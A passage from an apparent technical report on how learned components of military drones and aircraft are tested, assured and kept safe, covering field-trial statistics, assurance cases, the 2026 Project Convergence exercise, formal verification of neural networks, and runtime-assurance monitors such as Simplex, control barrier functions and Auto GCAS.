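| War | 10% | 90% | 7.25% |

More trials in the desert would make the 1.25 per cent estimate more precise but no closer to 7.25 per cent. Testers can avoid that mistake by reporting each condition separately, but then each condition needs its own 300 trials without an error to support an error rate below 1 per cent. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three sensors make 60 combinations, which would require 18,000 trials.

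An enemy also chooses conditions deliberately. Once they learn that the recogniser is weak in woodland, they will put their tanks there, and the worst rate in the table becomes the one that matters. A failure that testers saw once and dismissed as rare can then happen often.

The recogniser also works with other subsystems. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 works on autonomous weapons and trust. They warn that operational reliability "cannot be fully assured", because subsystems interact unpredictably and operations bring unexpected situations. That is surely right, but the review doesn't show how large the problem is, because more than half of the works it lists are position papers and few report a measured failure rate.

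### What simulation can add

A simulator can run thousands of flights overnight without risking real aircraft, and it can repeat a flight with one detail changed. It is most useful for finding failures, because testers can set up difficult cases instead of waiting for them to occur.

Suppose fog and camouflage occur together on one mission in 1,000, and the recogniser fails on a tenth of those missions. An ordinary sample of missions would contain about one such failure in 10,000. If the simulator puts fog and camouflage in half of 1,000 runs, testers will see about 50 failures. They then correct for having chosen the conditions by giving each failure the weight

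(how often the condition occurs in reality) / (how often it occurs in the simulator) = 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002

Fifty failures at that weight, divided by 1,000 runs, give the right answer of 1 in 10,000. The technique is importance sampling.

Software can also search for the difficult cases. In 2015, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere tried a method called adaptive stress testing on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A learning program controlled the other aircraft and the sensor noise. It earned a reward for causing a near-collision, and a larger one if the events leading up to it were likely. In 2023, Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan used a related method on self-driving cars and reported that it made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

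The weak point is the numerator of the weight, which depends on how often fog and camouflage will occur together in a war that has not started. If they actually occur together in one mission in 20, the failure rate is 1 in 200. Searching harder for failures does not correct a wrong estimate of how often these conditions occur.

A simulator also contains only what its programmers thought to include. If a share d of wartime situations falls outside the simulator's mix, the system could fail in all of them, so the only guaranteed limit on the wartime failure rate is the simulated rate plus d. To prove a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the simulator's scenes would have to match the war's to within less than 1 part in 10,000. Nobody can show such a close match for dust, engine heat and human cunning. The true rate may be much lower than this limit, but 30,000 simulated flights without a failure cannot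 prove that it is.

Images are a particular difficulty. In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues at Duke University and the Air Force Research Laboratory trained radar recognisers entirely on simulated images and tested them on real ones. The differences between the two seriously reduced accuracy at first, but the researchers recovered much of the loss by changing how they trained the networks. They could do this because they had real radar images of the same vehicles to check against, which an army may lack for an enemy's new tank.

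### Assurance cases

Neither field trials nor simulation can establish how a system will perform in war, so engineers combine them with other evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British defence has long required a similar argument, called a safety case. The best-known version for machine learning is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, each producing documents and part of the argument. For the drone's recogniser, the stages might go as follows.

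1. Scoping. Engineers describe the drone, its mission and its surroundings, and decide which of its safety requirements depend on the network. One might be that the drone must not report civilian vehicles as tanks.
2. Safety requirements. They turn this into something measurable, such as labelling at most one tractor in 10,000 as a tank from heights of 100 to 400 metres. They also list the changes in light, dust and angle that the network has to cope with.
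3. Data. They state what the pictures must contain and check that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They divide them into a set for development, a set for the developers' own tests and a set for verification, and explain any gaps.
4. Learning. Developers train the network, test it and keep a log of their choices, including why they preferred one design to another.
5. Verification. People independent of the developers test the finished network on the verification pictures, which the developers have never seen. Mathematical proof can support the tests where it is feasible.
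6. Deployment. Engineers install the network on the drone, test the whole system, and arrange to monitor whether its inputs still fit the assumptions from the earlier stages. They also plan what the drone does when the network is wrong.

The method's main strength is that it makes people write down their assumptions. If they record "heights of 100 to 400 metres" in the second stage, a commander who wants to fly at 900 metres can see that the evidence doesn't cover that height. In the third stage, people could also have noticed that every tank in the MSTAR radar pictures stood on its own patch of grass.

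But AMLAS takes the required number of trials and the acceptable failure rate from the safety requirements of the wider system, rather than setting them itself. It also requires someone to describe the operating environment in advance, which is harder for a weapon than for a warehouse robot because an enemy will change the weapon's environment on purpose.

No complete AMLAS case for a weapon appears to be public. The published example closest in subject matter is civilian work from 2022, in which Hawkins and colleagues went through the AMLAS stages for a satellite that detects wildfires. The satellite has some of the drone's problems, including clouds, unfamiliar ground and limited computing power, but nobody is trying to hide the fires from it.

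### When the argument comes before the evidence

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified. He thought the main problem was that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

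Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, because a person whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will find some. She suggested that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead, and noted that there was little research on whether safety cases reduce accidents.

Machine learning increases the scope for this bias. The people who write the data requirements decide which terrain is relevant, which determines what failures the tests can find. If they leave out snow, even honest, well-documented tests will not reveal failures in snow.

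Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the people who operate the aircraft write them, and calling them "risk cases". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute have suggested listing the reasons each claim in a safety case might be false. Confidence in the claim then grows only as engineers eliminate those reasons. For the recogniser, one reason would be that it may be relying on the ground instead of the vehicle, which Shaya's experiment with the blanked-out pictures would test. This method should help against unintentional bias, but it won't help much if the team has a delivery date and nobody outside it has the authority to refuse approval.

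### The National Academies' advice and what followed

The US Air Force asked the National Academies how it should test AI, and the Academies published their report in 2023. The report is now mostly of historical interest. The committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable way to test systems that contain AI. It recommended putting a senior leader in charge of AI testing and having teams attack the models. It also recommended testing throughout a system's life, as software companies do, because models and the conditions they work in change after delivery.

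The Pentagon has since produced much of the missing guidance. Its office for operational testing issued a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and a guidebook for testing during development followed in early 2025. The Pentagon's AI office has also paid for shared test software. Kitware's Natural Robustness Toolkit, for example, alters pictures to imitate a different camera height, a different lens or haze, so testers can see where a recogniser starts to fail before they fly it. In May 2025, however, the defence secretary cut the operational testing office by about half.

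Manuals can require testers to consider unfamiliar conditions, but someone has to take the equipment outdoors to run the 18,000 trials, or any fraction of them.

### Ten days in the Mojave

The US Army's largest recent attempt was Project Convergence-Capstone 6, which ran from 20 to 29 July 2026 at Fort Irwin in California. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations were being evaluated, with troops from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The opponent was the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which knows the ground and could act freely. Brigadier Karen Peek of the British Army told reporters that this made the exercise more demanding than a scripted simulation. Such an opponent also addresses one of the objections above, because it looks for the conditions in which equipment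 fails.

Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the exercise, in which some 9,700 soldiers took part at temperatures of about 43°C. A number of drones and communications systems did not work as expected. An Anduril drone had to land because it was too hot. Other drones lost contact with their operators behind mountains. A drone from Theiss UAV Solutions took ten minutes to launch after a long wait for its battery to charge, whereas Ukrainian soldiers can launch one of the same size in under a minute.

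Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, goes further in its summary of the same report and writes that American AI systems proved incapable of fighting. The faults it lists are overheated servers, flat batteries and antennas that soldiers had to wrap in wet T-shirts, which don't support that conclusion. Kommersant's *Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026) adds that digital maps of the terrain were not always available.

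The most detailed first-hand account of the drones is DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), by a reporter who spent four days there. It lets readers sort the problems by what failed.

| Reported problem | What failed | What it says about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drones, servers and batteries overheated | Cooling and power | Nothing about its judgement, though it cannot run on a hot computer |
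| Drones lost contact behind ridges | Radio link | The aircraft still depended on their operators |
| Jamming spoiled the video until soldiers flew higher | Radio link | Nothing about recognition |
| A soldier reported a 30-second delay, which the maker disputes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Digital maps were sometimes missing | Unknown | Unknown |
| Soldiers made little use of the drones' AI functions | Possibly nothing | There were few results to judge |

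The last row matters most. Some of the drones could track a target automatically or fly home after losing their link, but soldiers told DefenseScoop that they identified targets themselves by watching the video. According to Minval's summary, the Journal also reported that the drones were not fully autonomous, that AI did not help their operators, and that ten-year-old Chinese drones could manage the same tasks. This is a serious criticism of what the Army has bought or how it trains people, but it does not show that a recogniser mistook a truck for a tank, or how often one would. No public account gives the number of vehicles that software identified or the number it got wrong, so an error rate cannot be calculated.

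Hardware faults still affect how well AI works in battle. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew Anduril's Bolt-M, said that the drone overheated during long searches for targets. Shorter flights give the recogniser fewer views of each vehicle. Hot ground can also hide a warm engine from a thermal camera. Desert heat therefore causes both an engineering problem and a distribution shift. When the drone overheats and lands early, the engineering problem hides the distribution shift.

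The Army kept vendors out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without their help. This made the trial more realistic, but it meant the companies could not quickly distinguish operator error from malfunction. A spokesman for Teledyne, which makes the Rogue 1 drone, said the operators had received very little training. The Army's evaluators are better able to distinguish the two because they compare soldiers' reports with the equipment's digital logs. But they were mainly studying the Army's new command network, and in August they had no results to share on its limits and capabilities.

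Some things went well. After losing two of its armoured vehicles, Lieutenant Nicholas LeClair's platoon set up a drone in a corner of the valley and destroyed passing enemy vehicles while staying out of sight. A Shadow drone stayed connected while the opposing force tried to disrupt it, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Sky News Arabia reports officials as saying that sharing data cut the time needed to plan missions and brief units by two thirds. That figure comes from the Army and doesn't measure whether the plans were better.

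The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, told DefenseScoop (2026) that the command network was "ready, but not done". The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* announcement calls it ready to scale, meaning that more units will receive it. Part of the battle was simulated. According to the U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, the exercise linked live troops with people in simulators and with forces that existed only in a computer. Simulation is a sensible way to add traffic to a command network, but it gives a recogniser no information about real tanks.

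All ten days took place in one desert in one July. Thousands of soldiers and dozens of devices produced a great deal of data, but it covers only one climate.

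## Can a neural network be proved safe before it is used?

Test flights, however many there are, try only some of the inputs a network could receive. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that the network meets a stated property for every input in a defined set. Researchers can now do this within minutes for small networks that steer aircraft. They can prove much less about networks that recognise objects, mainly because nobody can define mathematically what such a network should do.

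### What a proof needs

An engineer gives the verification software a trained network, a range of inputs and a property the network should have for all of them. For a network that advises an aircraft how to avoid collisions, the range might be every situation in which another aircraft is close and directly ahead, and the property might be that the network never advises continuing on course. The software searches for a counterexample, an input in the range that breaks the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for the whole range, including inputs nobody has tested. If it finds one, the engineer has a specific failure to investigate. On hard problems, the software may run out of time before it does either.

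Even a tiny network can be awkward. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, x₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero. The engineer wants to prove that y stays below 0.3. It does, since y ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, but the simplest method cannot prove it.

### Bound propagation

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values forward through the network. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They are never negative, so h₁ and h₂ have the same limits. The method therefore puts y between 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The upper limit is too high to prove the claim.

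The 0.4 could never occur, because h₁ reaches 0.7 only when x₁ is 1.1, and h₂ falls to 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.9. Interval arithmetic does not account for both units using the same x₁.

One remedy is to split the region and calculate separate limits for each piece. If the software cuts the range of x₁ into k equal slices, the upper limit on y becomes 0.2 + 0.2/k. Two slices give exactly 0.3, which just fails to prove that y stays below 0.3. Three slices give 0.267 and complete the proof. Splitting x₂ instead would not lower the upper limit at all, so it matters which input is split. The number of pieces rises steeply with the number of inputs. Three slices for each of five inputs make 243 pieces, but halving the range of every number in the drone's colour picture would make 2 to the power of 921,600.

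The other remedy is to keep track of how each value depends on the inputs. Because both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged here, the software can substitute the formulas:

y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 1 − 2x₂

The x₁ terms cancel, and the software gets the true range of −0.2 to 0.2 without splitting. The exact range is harder to find when a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, because no single straight-line formula describes the output. The software can enclose the output between straight lines, but this is imprecise. For an input z between −1 and 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which allows an output of 0.5 when z is 0, although the real output is 0. Such errors build up from layer to layer. The software can remove them by treating positive and negative z as separate cases, but n ReLUs whose inputs could have either sign can produce 2ⁿ cases.

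### Constraint solving

A constraint solver works with the whole network at once. It takes the network's equations, the limits on the inputs and the opposite of the claim, and searches for values that satisfy all of them. In the example, the opposite of the claim is y ≥ 0.3. Since y = 1 − 2x₂, x₂ would have to be 0.35 or less, but the region starts at 0.4, so no solution exists and the claim is true.

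Larger networks have too many combinations of ReLU cases to try them all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that delays splitting units into separate cases for as long as it can. It builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear equations and inequalities. The solver gives every variable a trial value, allows some values to break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the limits on each variable, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units settled all the others.

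They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. For every known method that can solve all such problems, the time required grows exponentially in the worst case, although many practical problems are much easier.

### ACAS Xu

Katz and his colleagues at Stanford tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for a certified aircraft computer. Its developers found that 45 small neural networks could replace the table and take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right.

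Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in situations between the simulated ones. The Stanford team therefore wrote ten properties and tried to prove them. The table lists seven of these, with the two about an aircraft directly ahead combined in one row.

| Property | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
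| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
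| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

The team proved the other three properties for one network each, and one of those proofs took 50 hours. Proof time also depended on how large a range of inputs the proof covered. For one chosen situation, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same when each input changed by up to 0.01 on the network's scale, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

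The two properties were false for different reasons. In the last row of the table, Reluplex found a real fault, which also appeared in simulations and which the developers planned to fix by retraining. In the second row, the networks behaved acceptably but the property was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the other aircraft is already far away. Even with five clearly defined inputs, the engineers did not specify exactly what they wanted at the first attempt.

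The proofs had two other limitations. First, Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time. The team kept checking the accumulated error but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. Second, the properties describe only the advice the networks give at one moment. Proving that two aircraft will miss each other if they follow the advice also requires a model of how the aircraft move, and the team left that for later work.

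### What the best tools can do now

Since 2020, researchers have compared verification software in an annual competition, using the same problems and computers of equal cost. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Grants from the US Air Force and DARPA supported part of the work.

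The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. Three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, and resolved the case on which Reluplex had timed out. The property that took Reluplex 50 hours can now be checked at least 1,500 times faster, partly because computers are faster.

The winner was α,β-CROWN, by a team based at the University of Illinois. Like most of the leading tools, it uses graphics processors to propagate bounds through the network, and splits the problem into smaller ones when the bounds are too loose. It did much better on control tasks than on image tasks.

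| Problem set | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a simplified quadcopter | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Steering an aircraft along a taxiway | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognising indoor objects as the camera moves | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, networks trained to be provable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
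| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The people who propose problems often leave out the easy ones, so these figures are not success rates for each kind of network. For the networks trained to be provable, at least half of the problems were ones that α,β-CROWN had previously failed to solve within 100 seconds. It is still striking that no tool proved any traffic-sign property. Size alone doesn't determine whether a property can be proved, since α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allowed changes to only one pixel.

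Verification software can also have bugs. In a competition between thirteen verification tools, the organisers gave ten points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. Eight tools lost points for wrong answers. The winner gave one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Some of these errors were invalid counterexamples, which anyone can detect by running the network. A false proof is more dangerous because it can't be detected from the tool's output.

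Researchers at Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It made no errors in the main contest, but a few thousand correct answers can't prove that a verifier is free of bugs. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require tools to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

### Assured Autonomy

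DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to develop safety guarantees for whole vehicles with learned components, both during design and in operation. University teams demonstrated different parts of this work.

A team at the University of Pennsylvania studied a model racing car whose neural network steered by laser distance measurements. They combined the network with equations for the car's movement and the shape of the track, then tried to prove that the car would not hit a wall. Existing verification tools could handle about 40 laser beams, whereas a typical scanner has 1,081. When the team drove the real car in surroundings similar to those they had modelled, the verified networks tended to drive safely. However, the proofs did not cover the faulty readings that a real laser gives when it hits a reflective surface.

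Berkeley's team tested an experimental Boeing system that used a camera and a neural network to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a runway, but did not try to prove it safe. Their software varied conditions such as the time of day and the clouds in a flight simulator until the aircraft strayed from the line, and in some cases it left the runway. The team then worked out the causes and retrained the network, which removed several kinds of failure. Vanderbilt University's team developed NNV, which can verify a network together with a model of the machine it controls. NNV came fifth in the 2026 competition.

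*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace that kept a taxiing aircraft safe despite defects in its neural network. The engineers verified a model of the system around the network and added monitors that check the aircraft as it moves, so the aircraft's safety did not depend on a proof about the network.

Military certification gives engineers another reason not to rely on verifying the network itself. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined the parts of the US military's airworthiness handbook that apply to a neural network flying an aircraft. For two requirements, one on software hazards and one on system integration, they judged it impractical to verify everything the network might do. Proving ten properties would not be enough, because the requirements cover the whole control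 function. Rowanhill and colleagues called direct verification of such networks immature and proposed certifying a filter on the network's commands instead.

### Why nobody can specify a civilian bus

The rule "do not hit an aircraft" is easy to express mathematically. An engineer can require that the distance ‖p − q‖ between two aircraft at positions p and q never falls below 150 metres. Instruments measure positions and speeds, and the laws of motion describe how they change over time.

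A verifier would need a formula that defines a civilian bus in terms of pixels to check that a network has identified one correctly. Engineers have no such formula, which is why they train networks to recognise vehicles.

Most image proofs avoid the problem by starting from a photograph that a person has already labelled. They prove that the network's label stays the same if every pixel changes by no more than a small amount. Randomised smoothing gives a statistical version of the same guarantee. Both methods cover only images that are almost identical to the original, so a guarantee for a photograph of a bus does not cover the same bus seen from the other side of the road. In the competition's camera-movement problems, the camera moved by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

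Networks that allow such proofs also tend to be less accurate. In one of the competition's problem sets, each pixel of a tiny photograph could change by about 3 per cent of its range. The better of two networks correctly labelled 57 per cent of unaltered pictures and provably kept the right label for 35 per cent under any such change. Ordinary adversarial training has reached much higher figures on the same test set, although its accuracy on altered pictures has been measured only against known attacks. Larger networks and more training data explain some of the difference.

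Another approach is to put a model of the camera inside the proof. In one set of problems, a network draws a picture of a vehicle at a stated distance, with four further numbers to vary the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. Engineers can then require the estimate to be close to the stated distance, which is a proper specification. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems. But the proof, like a simulated test, applies only to pictures that the first network can draw. If that network has never learned to draw snow or a camouflage net, the proof does not cover them.

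In 2022, Xie, Kersting and Neider proposed using a neural network in the specification itself. An engineer could then specify that a car must stop whenever a separate network detects a stop sign. But if that network misses a sign, the car can drive past it without violating the specification.

Better image models would not fully solve the problem for weapons, because civilian status is not a visual property. A bus full of soldiers may look exactly like a bus full of schoolchildren. Whether an attack is lawful depends on who is inside and how they are using the bus, and even a perfect description of what buses look like would not include that information.

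Engineers can still prove conditional statements, for example that a drone will stay at least 50 metres from a bus as long as its estimate of the bus's position is never more than 5 metres out. They then need field trials to support the condition, and those trials are limited in sample size and terrain. The proof also assumes that the network has detected the bus, because otherwise the drone has no position to keep away from.

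## How can a simple controller keep a learned one within safe limits?

When engineers cannot prove that a neural network will fly an aircraft safely, they can use runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor watches the unverified network and overrides it before it breaks a safety limit. The safety argument then depends on the monitor and whatever takes over, so the network's size and opacity matter much less. Runtime assurance has a better record in real aircraft than explanation, adversarial training or formal proof, although most of that record comes from aircraft flown by human pilots.

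### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Lui Sha developed the idea in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute so that engineers could install new control software on a running machine without endangering it. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented an early version for industry, and by 1998 Sha's group was calling the design Simplex.

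In 2001 Sha summed up the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity". Suppose, for example, that a programmer has a fast sorting program that may contain errors and a slow one that she has proved correct. She can run the fast program, then use a short check to confirm that its output is in order and contains the same items as the original list. If the check fails, she runs the slow program instead. The result is always right, and the program she doesn't trust affects only the speed. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm and gain the features of another.

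An aircraft cannot repeat the last second of its flight the way a computer can sort a list again, so the monitor has to act before a mistake does harm. Making it act in time is the hard part of the design.

The Air Force Research Laboratory adopted the idea for aircraft and called it "run time assurance" in a 2013 study. It also funded a three-year project, led by the engineering firm Barron Associates, that extended Simplex with a choice of several backup controllers. The project applied the method at several levels at once, from the controls that keep one aircraft stable to the software that plans a fleet's mission.

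In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft whose software is too complex to certify in the usual way. In the paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the second edition, published in 2021. They came from the Technical University of Munich, the German Aerospace Center, Boeing, a small autonomy company and the US Federal Aviation Administration. The standard is civilian, but Air Force researchers contributed to it.

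### What each part does

The table lists the standard's names for the parts and what each might be on a drone whose neural network steers it to follow a truck.

| Part | Name in F3269 | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | Complex function | The network that follows the truck |
| Monitor | Safety monitor | A short program that compares position and speed with set limits |
| Backup | Recovery function | A plain autopilot that stops the drone and makes it hover |
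| Switch | RTA switch | Code that sends one set of commands to the motors |
| Input check | Input manager | A program that compares satellite position with other sensors |

The monitor, switch and backup must meet the level of assurance that the authorities would have demanded of the network, which is the highest level if a network failure could destroy the aircraft. That is feasible because these parts are small. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that the work gets no harder as the main controller grows, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. They still want some evidence that the main controller is safe, and treat runtime assurance as an addition to it.

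The monitor has to hand control to the simple controller while the machine can still avoid breaking a limit. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash. Hobbs and her colleagues therefore distinguish allowed states, in which the machine is not breaking a limit, from safe states, from which it can avoid ever breaking one.

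In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA used theorem-proving software to establish what engineers must show about any Simplex system. The system must start in a safe state. Whenever the monitor's condition fails, the aircraft must still be in a state that the backup can handle, and from any such state the backup must keep the aircraft safe for as long as the backup is in control. Engineers don't need to know how the untrusted controller works, only limits on what it can do, such as a top speed. In an example where one drone follows another, the proof showed that the engineers had to add a limit on the time between the monitor's checks.

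### When must the monitor act?

Suppose a learned controller is driving a vehicle towards a wall at 20 m/s, and the backup can brake at 5 m/s². The stopping distance is

v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m

The monitor also needs time to check the sensors and hand over control. If this takes 0.5 seconds at constant speed, the vehicle travels another 10 metres. If the position sensor can be wrong by 5 metres, the vehicle may be that much closer to the wall than measured. The monitor must therefore act when the measured distance falls to 55 metres.

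The monitor acts when the sensor measures 55 metres to the wall. The next table shows what happens if the vehicle is actually closer than that.

| Sensor error | True distance when the monitor acts | Distance left for braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 55 m | 45 m | Stops 5 m short |
| 5 m | 50 m | 40 m | Stops at the wall |
| 10 m | 45 m | 35 m | Hits at 7 m/s |
| 15 m | 40 m | 30 m | Hits at 10 m/s |

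If the sensor error is 5 metres more than assumed, the vehicle hits the wall at 7 m/s, about 25 km/h. A braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so it is still moving quite fast if it falls even slightly short of the distance it needs. Weaker braking has a similar effect. On a wet surface that allows only 4 m/s² of deceleration, the vehicle needs 50 metres to stop, and with the assumed 5 metres of sensor error it hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

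The engineer also has to assume the worst command that the untrusted network can send, rather than constant speed. If the network accelerates the vehicle at 3 m/s² during the half-second delay, the vehicle is going 21.5 m/s when the brakes come on, and the monitor should have acted at about 62 metres.

### The smallest safe change

Simplex leaves the network in full control until the last safe moment and then takes control away completely. Newer filters adjust each command only as much as safety requires. They rely on a control barrier function, h, which is zero or more in safe states. For the vehicle, with d as the distance to the wall and delay and sensor error left out, a suitable function is

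h = d − v² / (2a)

This is the distance to spare after an emergency stop. The filter accepts a command u only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here x is the state of the machine (for the vehicle, its distance and speed), ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. Near the limit it may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all, so the machine never crosses it. The filter then picks the acceptable command closest to the one the network wanted:

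minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

In the braking example, u is the acceleration and α(h) can simply be h multiplied by 1 per second. The distance falls at a rate v and the speed changes at a rate u, so ḣ = −v − vu/a. The condition becomes

u ≤ a(h/v − 1)

Suppose the vehicle is moving at 20 m/s and the network keeps asking to accelerate at 2 m/s².

| Distance to the wall | Spare distance h | Highest safe command | Command sent |
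|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | +5 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The filter first changes the command at 68 metres, and gently, whereas a switch without margins would act at 40 metres. If α were four times as steep, the filter would first act at 47 metres and then brake harder. The choice of α affects how the ride feels and how much freedom the network keeps, but not the guarantee.

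With one limit, the minimisation can be solved with an exact formula, which takes hardly any computing. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, used it in simulation to keep an aircraft away from other aircraft and behind a geofence, a boundary on the map that it must not cross. But the formula can produce commands that the machine cannot carry out. The vehicle's filter never commands more than 5 m/s² of braking, because the stopping distance is built into h. Molnar and colleagues did not cap their aircraft's commands, and they acknowledge that clipping them to what the aircraft can manage would lose the formal guarantee. Instead, they adjusted the controllers until the commands stayed reasonable in their simulations.

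### Auto GCAS

The best-proven runtime assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. The US Air Force began installing it on F-16s in 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

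Castrejon (2023), in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, credits the system with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft by June 2023. The count is not independent, because Castrejon works for the laboratory that helped develop the system, but a case like the one in Arizona, where the pilot was unconscious, is hard to dispute.

Auto GCAS solves an unusually easy problem. The ground is a stationary hazard that does not use deception, and the same manoeuvre works almost every time. Trained pilots also rarely fly towards the ground by mistake, whereas a neural network might approach a limit several times a minute, in ways no pilot would. The number of pilots saved is therefore weak evidence of how often a monitor would have to correct a network, or how often the correction would work.

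### Neural networks in the X-62A

Engineers try to work out what could go wrong before they put a learned controller in a real aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) does this for a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation beside a lead aircraft with a human pilot. The analysts drew a diagram of every person and device that gives commands, then asked whether each command could be dangerous if it came when it shouldn't, failed to come, came at the wrong time or lasted too long. For example, a turn away from the lead aircraft could be dangerous if it came late or lasted too long.

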